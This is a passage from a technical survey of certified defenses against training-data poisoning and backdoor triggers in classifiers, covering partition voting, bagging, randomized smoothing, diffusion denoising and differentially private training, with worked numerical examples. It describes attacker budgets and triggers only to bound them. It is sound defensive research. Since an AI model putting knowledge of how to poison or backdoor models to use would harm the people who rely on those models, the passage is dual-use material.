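For the collective certificate, let A_g be 1 if the attacker controls base model g and 0 if not. Let n_j(y) be the number of votes for class y on test input x_j, and let c_j be the predicted class. After the attack, c_j keeps at least

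n_j(c_j) − Σ_g A_g · 1[f_g(x_j) = c_j]

votes, and a rival y has at most

n_j(y) + Σ_g A_g · 1[f_g(x_j) ≠ y].

The program finds the values of A_g that put a rival ahead on as many test inputs as possible, given that the attacker controls at most r_ins + r_del + 2r_mod of the models that share a hash function. Subtracting the maximum number of inputs on which a rival can get ahead from the total number of test inputs gives the number of predictions guaranteed to survive. Hash bagging needs one variable per base model rather than one per training example, so there are 2^G possible attacks to consider instead of 2^N.

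A small case shows why the joint guarantee can be stronger. Five base models classify three photographs as cat or dog, and the attacker can insert one example.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph 1 | cat | cat | cat | dog | dog |
| Photograph 2 | dog | dog | cat | cat | cat |
| Photograph 3 | cat | cat | dog | cat | dog |

Cat wins each vote by 3 to 2, so changing one cat vote overturns any one of the predictions, and none has an individual certificate at a budget of one. But no model votes for cat on all three photographs. An attacker who controls model C, for example, can overturn the first two predictions but not the third. The joint guarantee is therefore that at least one of the three predictions survives an attack on any one model, although it doesn't identify which prediction.

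For CIFAR-10 with 50 models and a budget of ten, individual certificates guaranteed 4,705 correct predictions out of 10,000. Treating all the test images as one problem raised this to 4,848, but the solver ran out of time before it found the exact answer. Splitting the images into small groups gave 5,113, because the solver could handle each group properly. This improvement of four percentage points is close to the gain from Finite Aggregation, but it adds no protection for any particular image.

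### Limiting the attacker's time

An attacker who can post one malicious page can often post thousands, so it is sometimes impossible to say how many examples an attacker might insert. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) instead assumes a limit on the attacker's time. Every training example carries the date it became available, such as an article's publication date. The paper assumes that the attacker can insert or remove any number of examples dated within the attack, but can't forge dates or touch other examples. An attack's earliness is the time from its first poisoned example to the end of data collection, and its duration is the time from its first poisoned example to its last. If an attack runs from the start of March to the end of May and data collection ends at the end of December, its duration is three months and its earliness is ten.

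Their defense, Temporal Aggregation, trains a new base model each period on the data from the latest n periods, and the latest k models vote. Suppose a news site trains a model every month on the last three months of headlines and lets the latest 24 models vote on the category of a new headline. If an attack has an earliness of four months, it can have affected only the four newest models. Suppose the older 20 cast 13 votes for politics, 5 for travel and 2 for other categories. Even if the four newest models all vote for travel, politics wins 13 to 9, however many headlines the attacker planted.

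A bound on an attack's duration has to cover attacks that ended some time ago, so the defender has to check every possible starting month. Each month's headlines go into n = 3 successive models, so an attack that lasts τ months can affect τ + n − 1 models, or six if it lasts four months.

This guarantee protects against many poisoned examples added in a short period, but not against a few spread over a long one. Eight poisoned headlines, one every three months, could reach all 24 models. Older models may also be out of date. Wang and Feizi's benchmark has 191,939 HuffPost headlines from 2012 to 2017 in 41 categories, and most categories appear in only some of the months. A model cannot vote for a category that was missing from its training data, so letting more old models vote protects against longer attacks but can reduce accuracy.

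### Predicting numbers instead of classes

Base models that predict a number, such as the price of a house, rarely agree exactly. Hammoudeh and Daniel Lowd showed that certified regression reduces to certified classification if the defense predicts the median of the base models' outputs.

Suppose nine base models, each trained on its own partition, value a house at 190, 200, 205, 210, 215, 220, 230, 240 and 400 thousand dollars. The median is 215. To certify an upper limit of 240, the defender turns each output into a yes-or-no vote on whether the price is at most 240. The median is at most 240 exactly when a majority votes yes. Here the vote is 8 to 1, so DPA's formula gives a radius of 3. The vote for a lower limit of 200 is also 8 to 1, so the prediction stays between 200 and 240 with up to three insertions or deletions. An average would have no such guarantee, because an attacker could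 move it any distance by making one poisoned model output a large enough price.

The certificate covers a range because even a harmless change to the data would usually move the median slightly. The defender can choose a wider range to get a larger radius, up to a maximum of 4 when the range contains all nine models' predictions. The attacker then needs to control five of the nine models to move the median outside the range.

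## How does averaging over random training sets give a guarantee?

The voting schemes above limit an attacker by fixing in advance which models each training example can affect. In randomized smoothing, the defender instead changes the training set at random many times, trains a model on each version and predicts the class that comes up most often. If the random changes are large compared with the attacker's, the versions made from poisoned data closely resemble those made from clean data, so the attacker can change the prediction only when the vote is close.

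### From noisy images to noisy training sets

The method began as a defense against attackers who alter the test image. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018) derived a guarantee from differential privacy, which bounds how much one record can change the probability of any outcome. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, then proved the best possible guarantee when the method adds Gaussian noise, a random number drawn from a bell curve, to every pixel.

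Cohen and colleagues' defender classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common class. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p the winning class's share of the copies, and Φ⁻¹ the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. No change to the image smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter the result, where the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.84, this limit is about 0.5, which is equivalent to changing one color value of one pixel by half its range. On ImageNet, they certified 49% of predictions as correct at that limit.

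Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* that the classifier in such a proof can be replaced by a function that takes a whole training set and a test input, trains a model and outputs the model's prediction. The training set then takes the place of the image, so the proof covers changes to the training set. The proof does not depend on how the model is trained, so it also applies to neural networks.

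### Training on random samples

Bagging randomizes the training set by training each model on a small random sample of it. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, proved that this old technique already provides a certificate.

Suppose the training set has n = 50,000 examples and each base model trains on 500 random draws from it, with repeats allowed. An attacker replaces r of the examples. Each draw misses the replaced examples with probability 1 − r/n, so a sample contains at least one of them with probability

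π(r) = 1 − (1 − r/n)^500.

One replaced example appears in 1% of samples, and at least one of ten appears in 9.5%. The other samples are just as likely after the attack as before, and they produce the same models. If π(r) is the share of samples that contain any of r replaced examples, then at worst the winning class loses π(r) of the vote and the runner-up gains the same share. The attack can't change the prediction as long as the winner's lead is larger than 2π(r).

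Suppose that a model trained on a random sample predicts truck with probability 0.75 and car with probability 0.20. If 32 examples are replaced, the probability π that a sample contains at least one of them is 0.274, so truck's probability stays at or above 0.476 and car's stays at or below 0.474. With 33 replacements, car could win, so the certified radius is 32. Even if every sample led to truck, the radius would be only 69, because more than half of all samples would contain at least one of 70 replaced examples.

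Smaller samples are harder to poison. With 50 draws instead of 500, the same class probabilities would give a radius of 320, but the base models would usually be less accurate, as with DPA's smaller partitions. Jia and colleagues observed this trade-off on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

### What the Neyman–Pearson lemma adds

This simple argument doesn't rule out a better proof that certifies more than 32 replacements. Jia and colleagues settle whether one exists with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from statistics about the best way to tell which of two probability distributions produced an observation. Here the observation is a sample of 500 examples, and the two distributions are random draws from the clean set and from the poisoned set.

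The defender knows that 75% of clean samples lead to truck, but not which ones. According to the lemma, truck loses the most if its votes come from the samples that the attack makes rarest. Samples that contain one of the 32 replaced examples cannot occur after the attack. In the worst case, all of these led to truck, and all samples that contain one of the attacker's new examples lead to car. The simple argument assumed the same worst case, so for replacements the lemma gives the same radius of 32. Jia and colleagues construct a learning algorithm that behaves this way, so any proof of a larger radius would have to assume something about the learning algorithm.

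The lemma gives larger radii against weaker attackers. Deleting examples can remove samples that lead to truck but cannot create new ones that lead to car. Truck stays ahead until it has lost samples equal to its entire 55% lead, so the prediction holds for up to 79 deletions. Inserting examples creates new samples that lead to car, but it also dilutes the old votes for truck and car in equal proportion, and the radius is 43 insertions. If the attacker can mix deletions, insertions and replacements, replacements are the most damaging, and the radius is 32 changes of any kind. A replacement counts as one change here, although it counts as two in the symmetric difference.

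The calculation is manageable because samples fall into only three kinds: those with an original example that the attacker removed, those with a new example, and those with neither. In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, Rose and Oprea (2026) note that this approach does not scale to schemes that combine sampling with general kinds of noise, and propose a broader method that includes bagging as a special case.

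On MNIST, Jia and colleagues trained 1,000 models, each on a random sample of 100 examples, and certified 91.1% of test images as correct against an attacker who can make up to 100 changes to the training set. With 100 changes, about 15% of samples contain a poisoned example. On the easier task of telling ones from sevens, with samples of 50 examples, they certified 96.95% against up to 50 changes.

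A defense that randomly flips pixels and labels throughout the training set certified nothing on the same task and budget. Its guarantee is measured in individual changed values, and an MNIST image has 784 pixels and a label. The defense must therefore withstand 785 changes to cover one arbitrarily altered image, and 39,250 to cover 50. By contrast, leaving an example out removes its influence completely, however much the attacker has altered it.

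### What a finite number of models can establish

The class probabilities of 0.75 and 0.20 are averages over all 50,000^500 possible samples. Nobody can train that many models, so the defender trains N models on random samples and estimates the probabilities from their votes. The estimates could be too favorable by chance, so the certificate has to allow for this.

Jia and colleagues use Clopper–Pearson intervals, a standard way to bound an unknown probability from a count. Suppose 750 of 1,000 models vote for truck. The lower bound on the probability of a truck vote is the value at which the chance of getting 750 or more such votes equals the chance of error the defender accepts. The defender calculates an upper bound on the runner-up's probability in a similar way, then uses the two bounds instead of the raw vote shares to calculate the radius.

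The accepted error is very small because the same 1,000 models certify all the test images. Jia and colleagues allow a 0.1% chance that any certificate in the test set is wrong. They divide this by 10,000 test images and again by ten classes, which leaves one in a hundred million for each estimate. With 750 votes for truck and 200 for car, the bounds are then about 0.668 and 0.277, and the radius falls from 32 to 21. Ten times as many models with the same vote shares would raise it to 28. Smoothing defenses train thousands of models partly because extra models narrow the intervals, although they do not change the underlying probabilities.

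If the lower bound for the leading class does not exceed the upper bound for the runner-up, the defense abstains and gives no prediction. With 1,000 models, it would abstain on a vote of 520 to 450. An abstention counts as an error in certified accuracy.

### Random samples or fixed partitions?

DPA uses a fixed partition of the data, so it requires no estimation. Its certificates are exact for the models trained and cannot fail by chance, and the defense never abstains. Levine and Feizi argue that DPA loses little by fixing the partition. They compare training sets of 50 examples from a dataset of 60,000, with 200 flipped labels. If each model draws its examples at random, without repeats, 15.4% of models receive a flipped label. With fixed partitions, the figure is at most 16.7%. Random draws do slightly better because two flipped labels sometimes land in the same sample, whereas the figure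 for partitions is the worst case, in which every flipped label lands in a different partition. The margin of error from estimating with a realistic number of models can easily outweigh this advantage.

In the truck example, DPA certifies more insertions or deletions than bagging, but fewer replacements. If 100 fixed partitions of 500 examples produced 75 votes for truck and 20 for car, DPA would certify 27 insertions or deletions but only 13 replacements. Bagging with 1,000 models and the same vote shares certifies 21 changes, all of which may be replacements. In practice, Levine and Feizi report that the median certificates of Jia and colleagues are smaller than their own on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

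Training compute depends on the size of the samples. Training 1,000 models on 500 examples each means processing 500,000 examples per pass, ten times the CIFAR-10 training set, while DPA's models together process each example once. But for MNIST, Jia and colleagues usually train 1,000 models on 30 examples each, a total of 30,000 examples per pass, or half the training set.

The bagging proof allows the learning algorithm to be random, because the class probabilities average over the algorithm's random choices as well as over the samples. This is a practical advantage over DPA, which needs exactly repeatable training, which is difficult to achieve on graphics processors.

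However, the proof concerns the vote of infinitely many models, so it does not cover an attacker who knows which examples a particular ensemble drew. Chen and colleagues treated the samples as fixed and known, which is why they could certify nothing for ordinary bagging with 50 models at a budget of five poisoned examples. If 50 models each draw 1,000 of 50,000 examples, an example lands in one sample on average, but a few land in six or seven by chance. An attacker who poisoned five of those could reach more than half of the models. A defender can prevent this by drawing the samples only after data collection has ended.

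### Flipping labels without training an ensemble

If the attacker can change only labels, the defender can keep all the images and randomize the labels alone. Rosenfeld and colleagues flip each training label independently with probability q. Suppose there are two classes, and let p be the winning class's share of the vote over all possible relabelings. The prediction survives r deliberate flips if

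r ≤ −ln(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) ln((1 − q)/q)).

With q = 0.3 and p = 0.99, this certifies only four flips. To certify 100 flips, p must be within about 10^−30 of one. A unanimous vote of 1,000 models would establish only that p is at least about 0.99, so sampling cannot produce useful certificates here. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore restrict training to a linear classifier on fixed features so that they can calculate a bound on p directly.

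As in SS-DPA, the features must not depend on the labels under attack. The linear classifier fits them to labels of 0 and 1 by least squares. For any test input, its output is a weighted sum of the training labels,

α₁y₁ + α₂y₂ + … + αₙyₙ,

and it predicts class 1 if the sum is at least 1/2. The weights αᵢ depend on the images but not on the labels, so the defender can compute them once and never has to retrain. Under random flips, the sum behaves like a weighted count of coin tosses. The Chernoff bound, a standard inequality for sums of independent random terms, limits the probability that it ends up on the wrong side of 1/2:

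P(Σ αᵢyᵢ ≤ 1/2) ≤ min over t > 0 of e^(t/2) · Π E[e^(−tαᵢyᵢ)].

Here E denotes the average over the random flip of one label, and the product is over all the labels. Finding the best t takes a short numerical search for each test input. The certificate involves no sampling, so it has no failure probability, and the procedure takes about as much computation as ordinary linear classification.

The table shows one noise level per dataset. Dogfish is a set of 1,800 training photographs of dogs and fish from ImageNet. Figures marked "at least" are the certified accuracy at one flip.

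| Dataset | Flip probability (q) | Accuracy without poisoning | Certified at 100 flips | Certified at a larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ones and sevens | 0.3 | 94.5% | 89.2% | 57.3% at 1,000 |
| MNIST, all digits | 0.05 | under 60% | 49.5% | 20.1% at 500 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.012 | at least 71.8% | 62.3% | 12.0% at 400 |
| Dogfish | 0.0001 | at least 89.5% | 51.7% | 32.7% at 150 |

The method does better on the photographs of CIFAR-10 than on the ten handwritten digits, which are normally much easier to classify. The difference comes from the features. For CIFAR-10, Rosenfeld and colleagues used features from a network trained with SimCLR on the unlabeled images. For the ten digits, they used only 30 components from a simpler statistical method. To distinguish ones from sevens, they used features from a network trained on the other eight digits.

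More noise allows a larger radius for the same p, but it also brings the vote closer to a tie. For ones and sevens, raising q from 0.3 to 0.475 increased certified accuracy from 40.9% to 63.8% at 2,000 flips, but lowered it from 94.0% to 72.9% at one flip. The harder datasets did best with very little noise. At the setting used for Dogfish, a random relabeling usually changes none of the 1,800 labels, and the certificate depends on the tiny probability that many of them flip at once.

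Rosenfeld and colleagues also attacked their own models. Without the defense, 23 or fewer label flips were enough to change the prediction on more than 99% of the Dogfish test images, while the smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 81.3% against 23 flips. For ones and sevens, the smoothed classifier's accuracy under attack was less than ten percentage points above its certified accuracy, so the certified accuracy can't be far below the true worst-case accuracy.

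### Removing noise before training

In a clean-label attack, the attacker keeps the labels correct and alters the pixels of some training images too slightly for a person to notice. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024), in *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, return to Gaussian noise to counter such attacks. They add it to every training image and then apply a diffusion model, a neural network trained to remove noise from images. They train a classifier on the cleaned images, repeat the process with fresh noise, and combine the classifiers' predictions by vote. The denoising counts as part of the learning algorithm, so Cohen and colleagues' radius of σΦ⁻¹(p) still applies, now to the training set as a whole. The diffusion model itself must be free of poison, since the proof assumes it is fixed.

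Like the guarantee of Weber and colleagues, the certificate covers attacks up to a given total change in the training set's pixels, however many images are changed. It does not cover inserted images or new labels. Hong and colleagues trained 10,000 CIFAR-10 models in 1.7 days on one graphics processor, at 15 seconds per model. If all 10,000 agree and the accepted failure probability is 0.1%, the radius is about 3.2σ. With 1,000 models it would be about 2.5σ, so training ten times as many models increases the radius by less than a third.

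The largest possible radius is therefore about 3.2 at σ = 1, the highest noise level that Hong and colleagues tested. Dividing it equally among 500 images, 1% of the training set, allows a change of 0.0064 per image. Under the theory of Gaussian noise, the changes can instead be combined by their squares, which would allow 0.14 per image. The noise moves each image by about 55, since a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 color values. Accuracy without poisoning ranged from 92% to 58%, depending on the noise level.

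The defense stopped far more attacks in tests than it can certify against. Hong and colleagues ran published attacks against a pretrained network that the defender adapts to new data. Without the defense, the Poison Frogs attack succeeded 99% of the time and Bullseye Polytope 100%. Denoising with σ = 0.1 reduced these rates to 0% and 4%, and accuracy fell by only about 0.3 percentage points. When the defender trained a network from scratch, attacks still succeeded 2% to 16% of the time. Hong and colleagues report that a single training run is often enough for this protection, but a single run gives no certificate, and an attack designed around the denoiser might succeed more often.

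To recover some of the lost accuracy, Hong and colleagues use warm starts, either beginning with a pretrained model or first training for a few passes on the original images, before any noise or denoising. They state that the guarantee still holds in both cases. This is true for a pretrained model as long as the attacker had no influence on it. It is doubtful for training on the original images, because the smoothing proof requires that poisoned data reach the model only through the noise, and these images may be poisoned and would affect the starting weights directly.

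## Can noise inside the training process give a guarantee?

Bagging and denoising randomize the data before training begins. A defender can also leave the data unchanged and add noise to the training steps. Researchers developed this kind of training to protect privacy. For example, a hospital that publishes a model may want to hide whether a particular patient's record was in the training set, so it limits how much any one record can affect the model. The same limit restricts what an attacker can achieve with a poisoned record.

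### A limit on one record's influence

Differential privacy makes the limit precise. Let M(D) be the model that a randomized training algorithm produces from the training set D. The algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two training sets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible models,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, changing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1.105. A positive δ allows for rare exceptions and is usually tiny, such as one in 100,000.

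The usual way to train a neural network privately is DP-SGD, a modified form of stochastic gradient descent. At each step, ordinary training takes a small random batch of examples and computes each example's gradient, the change to the model's weights that would reduce the error on that example fastest. It then moves the weights by the average gradient. A poisoned photograph can have a very large gradient and dominate the step, so DP-SGD clips the gradients, shortening any longer than a limit C to length C. It then sums them and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.

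If σ is 3, a photograph in the batch can shift the sum by at most a third of the noise's standard deviation. If batches contain about 128 of 50,000 photographs, each photograph also appears in only about one batch in 390. These small influences add up over thousands of steps, and the defender calculates a total ε and δ for the whole run.

### From privacy to a certificate

Suppose private training on the clean data produces a model that labels a test photograph truck with probability pA and car, the runner-up, with probability pB. The defense predicts the most probable class, truck. Take δ = 0 for now, and let S be the set of all models that answer truck. One changed record can divide the probability of truck by at most e^ε. An attack that changes r records is a chain of r single changes, so it can divide that probability by at most e^(rε). In the same way, it can multiply the probability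 of car by at most e^(rε). This extension from one record to several is known as group privacy. Truck stays ahead as long as

e^(−rε) · pA > e^(rε) · pB, or r < ln(pA/pB) / (2ε).

With pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.05, the logarithm is 2.89. The prediction survives 14 changes if ε is 0.1, but only one if ε is 1. A δ of one in 100,000 makes almost no difference, since it adds only about 0.0003 to the bound on car's probability after 14 changes.

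The smallest ε doesn't always give the largest radius. A small ε requires more noise or fewer training steps, and both usually make the model less accurate. At ε = 0 the model can't depend on the data at all. Lower accuracy also weakens the certificate, because the leading class becomes less probable. If halving ε from 0.1 to 0.05 changed the two probabilities to 0.5 and 0.3, the radius would fall from 14 to 5.

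### What an attacker can gain on average

*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) uses group privacy to limit the attacker's expected success rather than to certify individual predictions. The attacker knows the training data, the algorithm and the noise distribution, but not the particular noise the defender draws. The attacker tries to minimize some quantity, such as the model's accuracy on test images. If the expected value of that quantity is J without poisoning, k changes to the training data cannot reduce it below e^(−kε)J.

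For example, if expected accuracy is 90% and ε is 0.1, accuracy after five changes is still at least 54.6%. The theorem also covers negative costs, and applying it to the error rate gives a much tighter bound here. Error can grow by a factor of at most e^0.5, from 10% to 16.5%, so accuracy stays at 83.5% or more. An attacker who wants to double the error needs at least seven changes.

This guarantee covers the expected performance of a single model trained with noise, so the defender doesn't have to train an ensemble. But it doesn't identify any individual prediction as safe, and the model the defender trains may perform worse than average.

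Ma and colleagues also attacked two older kinds of private learner, one that adds noise to the training objective and one that adds it to the finished model. Their attack chose which examples to alter and then adjusted them by gradient descent. It worked when it could alter enough examples, but it did less damage than the theoretical bound allows. Either better attacks exist or the bound is too pessimistic. Later work shows that, for DP-SGD, a pessimistic bound explains at least part of the gap.

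### Analyzing all the changes together

The group privacy bound is loose for Gaussian noise. Changing one record barely affects the probability of most outcomes, and the ratio reaches e^ε only for rare ones, but the chain argument multiplies by the full e^ε for every change. To protect the privacy of groups, Jiang (2024) instead analyzed the effect of a whole group of records directly in *Calibrating Noise for Group Privacy in Subsampled Mechanisms*. This reduced the noise required by more than a factor of ten in several practical settings, including the training of deep networks.

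In *Enhancing the Antidote*, Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2023) applied a direct analysis to poisoning and certified individual predictions. If each example enters a batch with probability q, at least one of r changed examples enters it with probability 1 − (1 − q)^r. Batches that contain no changed examples are unaffected. They reported guarantees more than twice as large as those of earlier certificates.

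That claim needs caution because *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (Saxena et al., 2026) identifies an error in the proof. The proof assumes that changing r examples can shift the sum of gradients by at most one clipped gradient. But each changed example can contribute a clipped gradient, so the shift can be r times as large. The corrected theorem replaces the noise level σ with σ/r.

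The correction is safe but very pessimistic, because it treats every batch that contains any changed example as if it contained all of them. With 100 changed examples and batches of about 128 from 50,000, about 77% of batches contain none, 20% contain one and fewer than 3% contain more. The error therefore leaves the published radii without a valid proof, but they may still be close to the true values.

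### Using every value of ε

The same training run satisfies differential privacy for many pairs of ε and δ. If δ is larger, ε can be smaller. A certificate based on one pair doesn't use the others, so Saxena and colleagues use the whole privacy profile, the curve that gives the smallest valid δ for each ε.

To apply the Neyman–Pearson lemma, as in the proof for bagging, the defender would need the best statistical test for telling a model trained on clean data from one trained on poisoned data. This test has no known simple form for thousands of DP-SGD steps. Saxena and colleagues prove that the profile contains the same information, and the defender can combine the profiles of individual steps numerically. Rose and Oprea use the hockey-stick divergence, the quantity behind the profile, to obtain tight certificates when the defender adds noise to the data instead of the training process.

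Let δ(ε) be the profile for an attack of a given size. The prediction holds if

max over ε of e^(−ε)(pA − δ(ε)) + max over ε of e^(−ε)(1 − pB − δ(ε)) > 1.

The first term is a lower bound on the probability of truck after the attack. The second is a lower bound on the probability of any answer other than car. If they add up to more than one, truck must still be more probable than car.

This test raises the radius from 14 to 18 even in the simple example with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0. The classes other than truck have a combined probability of 0.1, which r changes can raise to at most 0.1e^(rε), so truck has at least 1 − 0.1e^(rε). After 18 changes, truck still has at least 0.395, and car has at most 0.302.

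The gain is larger for DP-SGD. Saxena and colleagues trained a ResNet18 image classifier on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with σ = 3 and batches of about 128. They observe that at these settings, a step that includes each example with probability γ behaves much like plain Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ/γ. By this approximation, a run of T steps is like adding noise once with standard deviation σ/(γ√T), measured in changed examples. Eight passes through CIFAR-10 take 3,125 steps, which gives a standard deviation of about 21.

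Cohen and colleagues' formula for Gaussian noise then gives a radius of

21 · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)) / 2,

or about 30 insertions or deletions with the same probabilities of 0.9 and 0.05. For the same run, ε is about 0.15 at a δ of one in 100,000, and the basic group-privacy formula certifies only about nine changes. Choosing a larger δ recovers part of the difference.

Doubling the effective noise to enlarge the radius requires either twice the noise at each step or a quarter of the training passes. If this lowered the probability of "truck" to 0.6 and raised that of "car" to 0.2, the radius would instead fall to about 23.

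To preserve accuracy, Saxena and colleagues started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, which must be free of poison for the certificate to hold, and averaged each example's gradient over 50 altered copies of the image. They also froze the layers that normally rescale each image using statistics from the rest of its batch, because a poisoned image could otherwise affect the other images' gradients.

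Each mix of insertions and deletions is analyzed separately, so a budget of 100 means checking 101 cases. For DP-SGD, the certificate is tight, meaning no proof based only on the class probabilities and the clipped, noisy steps could certify more.

### Noisy training or separate partitions?

DP-SGD trains every model on the whole dataset. However, as in bagging but unlike in DPA, the defender has to estimate pA and pB by training many models, each with fresh noise.

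The extra training requires a lot of computation. In Saxena and colleagues' experiments, each DPA model trained for at most 400 passes over its own partition, so together the models processed each CIFAR-10 image at most 400 times. A thousand DP-SGD models with eight passes each would process every image 8,000 times, not counting the 50 altered copies.

To compare the proofs alone, suppose both methods give truck 90% of the vote and car 5%. The comparison also assumes that the probabilities for DP-SGD are exact and that DPA breaks ties in truck's favor. The DP-SGD figures below use the Gaussian approximation for eight passes through CIFAR-10. In the last row, both methods also add Gaussian noise to the test photograph, and the attacker can alter that photograph by one standard deviation of the noise.

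| | DPA, 100 partitions | DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|
| Training images available to each model | 500 | 50,000 |
| Insertions or deletions covered | 42 | about 30 |
| The same, if the attacker also alters the test image | 20 | about 22 |

DPA certifies more against changes to the training data alone. However, each of its models trains on only a hundredth of the data, so in practice the two methods won't produce the same vote shares. DPA does better when models trained on so little data are still accurate and agree with each other, while noisy training does better when splitting the data hurts accuracy more than the noise does.

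The largest possible radii are similar at these settings. DPA with 100 partitions can never certify more than 50 changes. With DP-SGD, 1,000 unanimous models would certify about 50 changes at a failure probability of 0.1%, and 10,000 would certify about 65.

The last row depends on how the two kinds of protection combine. For DP-SGD, both parts of the attack are shifts under Gaussian noise, and such shifts combine by their squares, so a moderate change to the test image uses up less of the radius. For DPA, Saxena and colleagues derive the combined profile

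δ_c(ε) = R/N + (1 − R/N) · δ_b(ε),

where R is the number of changed partitions, N is the total number of partitions and δ_b is the profile of the test-time noise. The proof gives up the changed partitions entirely and applies the profile of the test-time noise to the rest.

Saxena and colleagues tested both combinations on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They report higher certified accuracy than Liu and colleagues' approach gives for DP-SGD, but they don't claim a general advantage over DPA. The case for noisy training should be strongest on datasets such as ImageNet, where DPA loses much of its accuracy by splitting the data. Testing this would require training a large ensemble of private ImageNet models that each remain accurate despite the noise.

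## What if the attacker also changes the test input?

Even when the test input carries a trigger, a certificate for triggerless attacks shows that poisoning within the certified radius did not change the prediction on that input. Suppose a defender runs DPA on a photograph of a stop sign with a yellow square on it, and DPA predicts "speed limit" with a radius of 12. If the attacker inserted at most 12 training photographs, an ensemble trained on the clean data would also have predicted "speed limit", so the poison did not cause the error.

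The certificate proves that g(U, x̃) = g(T, x̃), where U is the poisoned training set, T is the clean one and x̃ is the input with its trigger. A defender against backdoors wants to prove that g(U, x̃) = g(T, x), where x is the input without the trigger. This also requires proving that g(T, x̃) = g(T, x), which means that the trigger alone does not change the prediction of a cleanly trained model.

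This assumption is plausible for a small yellow square, which is unlikely to affect a model trained without one. It is less plausible when the attacker designs the trigger carefully, because some changes to an input fool even models trained on clean data. *PECAN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2023) tested DPA on malicious programs that carried a trigger, and DPA certified a wrong prediction for 34% of them. The certificates covered all of the poison, so an ensemble trained on clean data would have made the same mistakes. For each of these programs, either the trigger fooled the ensemble without the poison, or the ensemble would have misclassified the program even without the trigger.

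### Adding noise to everything

To prove the missing step as well, Weber and colleagues' defense, RAB, treats the training inputs and the test input as one long list of numbers and applies randomized smoothing to all of it. The defender adds Gaussian noise to every training input, trains a model on the result and classifies a noisy copy of the test input. Cohen and colleagues' radius then applies to the combined length of the attacker's changes. If δ₁ to δ_m are the changes to m training inputs and δ_test is the trigger, the prediction holds as long as

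√(‖δ₁‖² + … + ‖δ_m‖² + ‖δ_test‖²) < σ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)) / 2.

As before, pA and pB are the vote shares of the winner and the runner-up.

If the attacker changes m training images by ε each, the combined length of the changes is √m·ε, which soon exceeds any radius that usable noise can provide. For example, MNIST has 13,007 training images of ones and sevens, with pixel values from 0 to 1. If ε is 1, the attacker can turn one black pixel white in an image, or change all 784 pixels by about 0.036. One poisoned image and a trigger of the same size have a combined length of 1.4. If the attacker poisons 1% of the images, or 130, the length is 11.4.

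Rose and Oprea compared their own method with RAB on this dataset, using 10,000 models. Once the accepted chance of error covers the whole test set, even a unanimous vote gives a radius of only about 3σ. With σ = 1, that radius covers a trigger and seven poisoned images. Covering 130 poisoned images would take a σ of almost 4, and noise that large would obscure the images, whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. Rose and Oprea conclude that RAB would lose its predictive performance before it could match the poison rates their method certifies.

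*Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising* (2024) describes the denoising defense for this setting too, with a limit on the length of the change to the test image. The changes to the training images still add up in the same way.

### Sampling before adding noise

RAB trains every model on all the poisoned examples. BagFlip, an earlier defense by the three researchers behind *PECAN*, draws a small random sample of the training set, as in bagging. Then, with a fixed probability, it replaces each feature of the sampled examples, such as a pixel value, with a random value. It does the same to their labels and to the features of the test input. The noise only has to hide the trigger and the few poisoned examples in the sample.

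Suppose the attacker may alter s features and the label of each of m training examples, and s features of the test input. If the defender draws k examples from the n in the training set, the number of poisoned ones, c, follows a binomial distribution with k draws and probability m/n. Together, the sample and the test input differ from their clean versions in up to c(s + 1) + s values. The defender computes how well the noise hides that many differences, averages over c, and finds the worst case with the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

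The certificate depends heavily on the amount of noise. Consider a black-and-white image, two classes, a one-pixel trigger and no poisoned training data. If the noise flips each pixel with probability 20%, the winning class needs 87.5% of the vote to be safe. In the worst case, its votes come mainly from the noisy images in which the trigger pixel keeps its original color, and the trigger reduces the share of such images from 80% to 20%. If the noise flips each pixel with probability 5%, this share falls from 95% to 5%, and the class needs 97.4% of the vote.

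Zhang and colleagues report that BagFlip could use 20% noise on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 and on EMBER, a malware dataset, they had to reduce the noise to 5% to keep the models accurate, and certified accuracy was low.

BagFlip bases its certificates on sampled votes, so the defender also has to train new models after a fixed number of predictions. The radius calculation has no simple formula, and preparing a table of values for MNIST took eight hours.

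### Separate budgets for each kind of change

Rose and Oprea generalize the combination of sampling and noise. Their threat model sets how many training examples the attacker can alter, how far each example's features can move, whether its label can change, and how far the test input can move. It does not include insertions or deletions. The defender chooses the sample size and the type of noise (Gaussian, Laplace, uniform or random flips), then assembles the certificate from standard parts instead of deriving a new proof for each combination.

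The parts are f-divergences, which measure how different two probability distributions are. Let ν be the distribution of the noisy samples and test inputs that the defender draws from clean data, and let ν′ be the distribution after the attack. For a convex function f with f(1) = 0, the divergence is

D_f(ν′‖ν) = E_ν[f(ν′/ν)],

the average of f over the ratio of the two probabilities. It is zero if the attack makes no difference. Training and classification cannot increase it, so the vote shares before and after the attack are at most as far apart as ν and ν′. The defender searches for the worst vote shares within that distance. If the winner still leads there, the prediction is certified.

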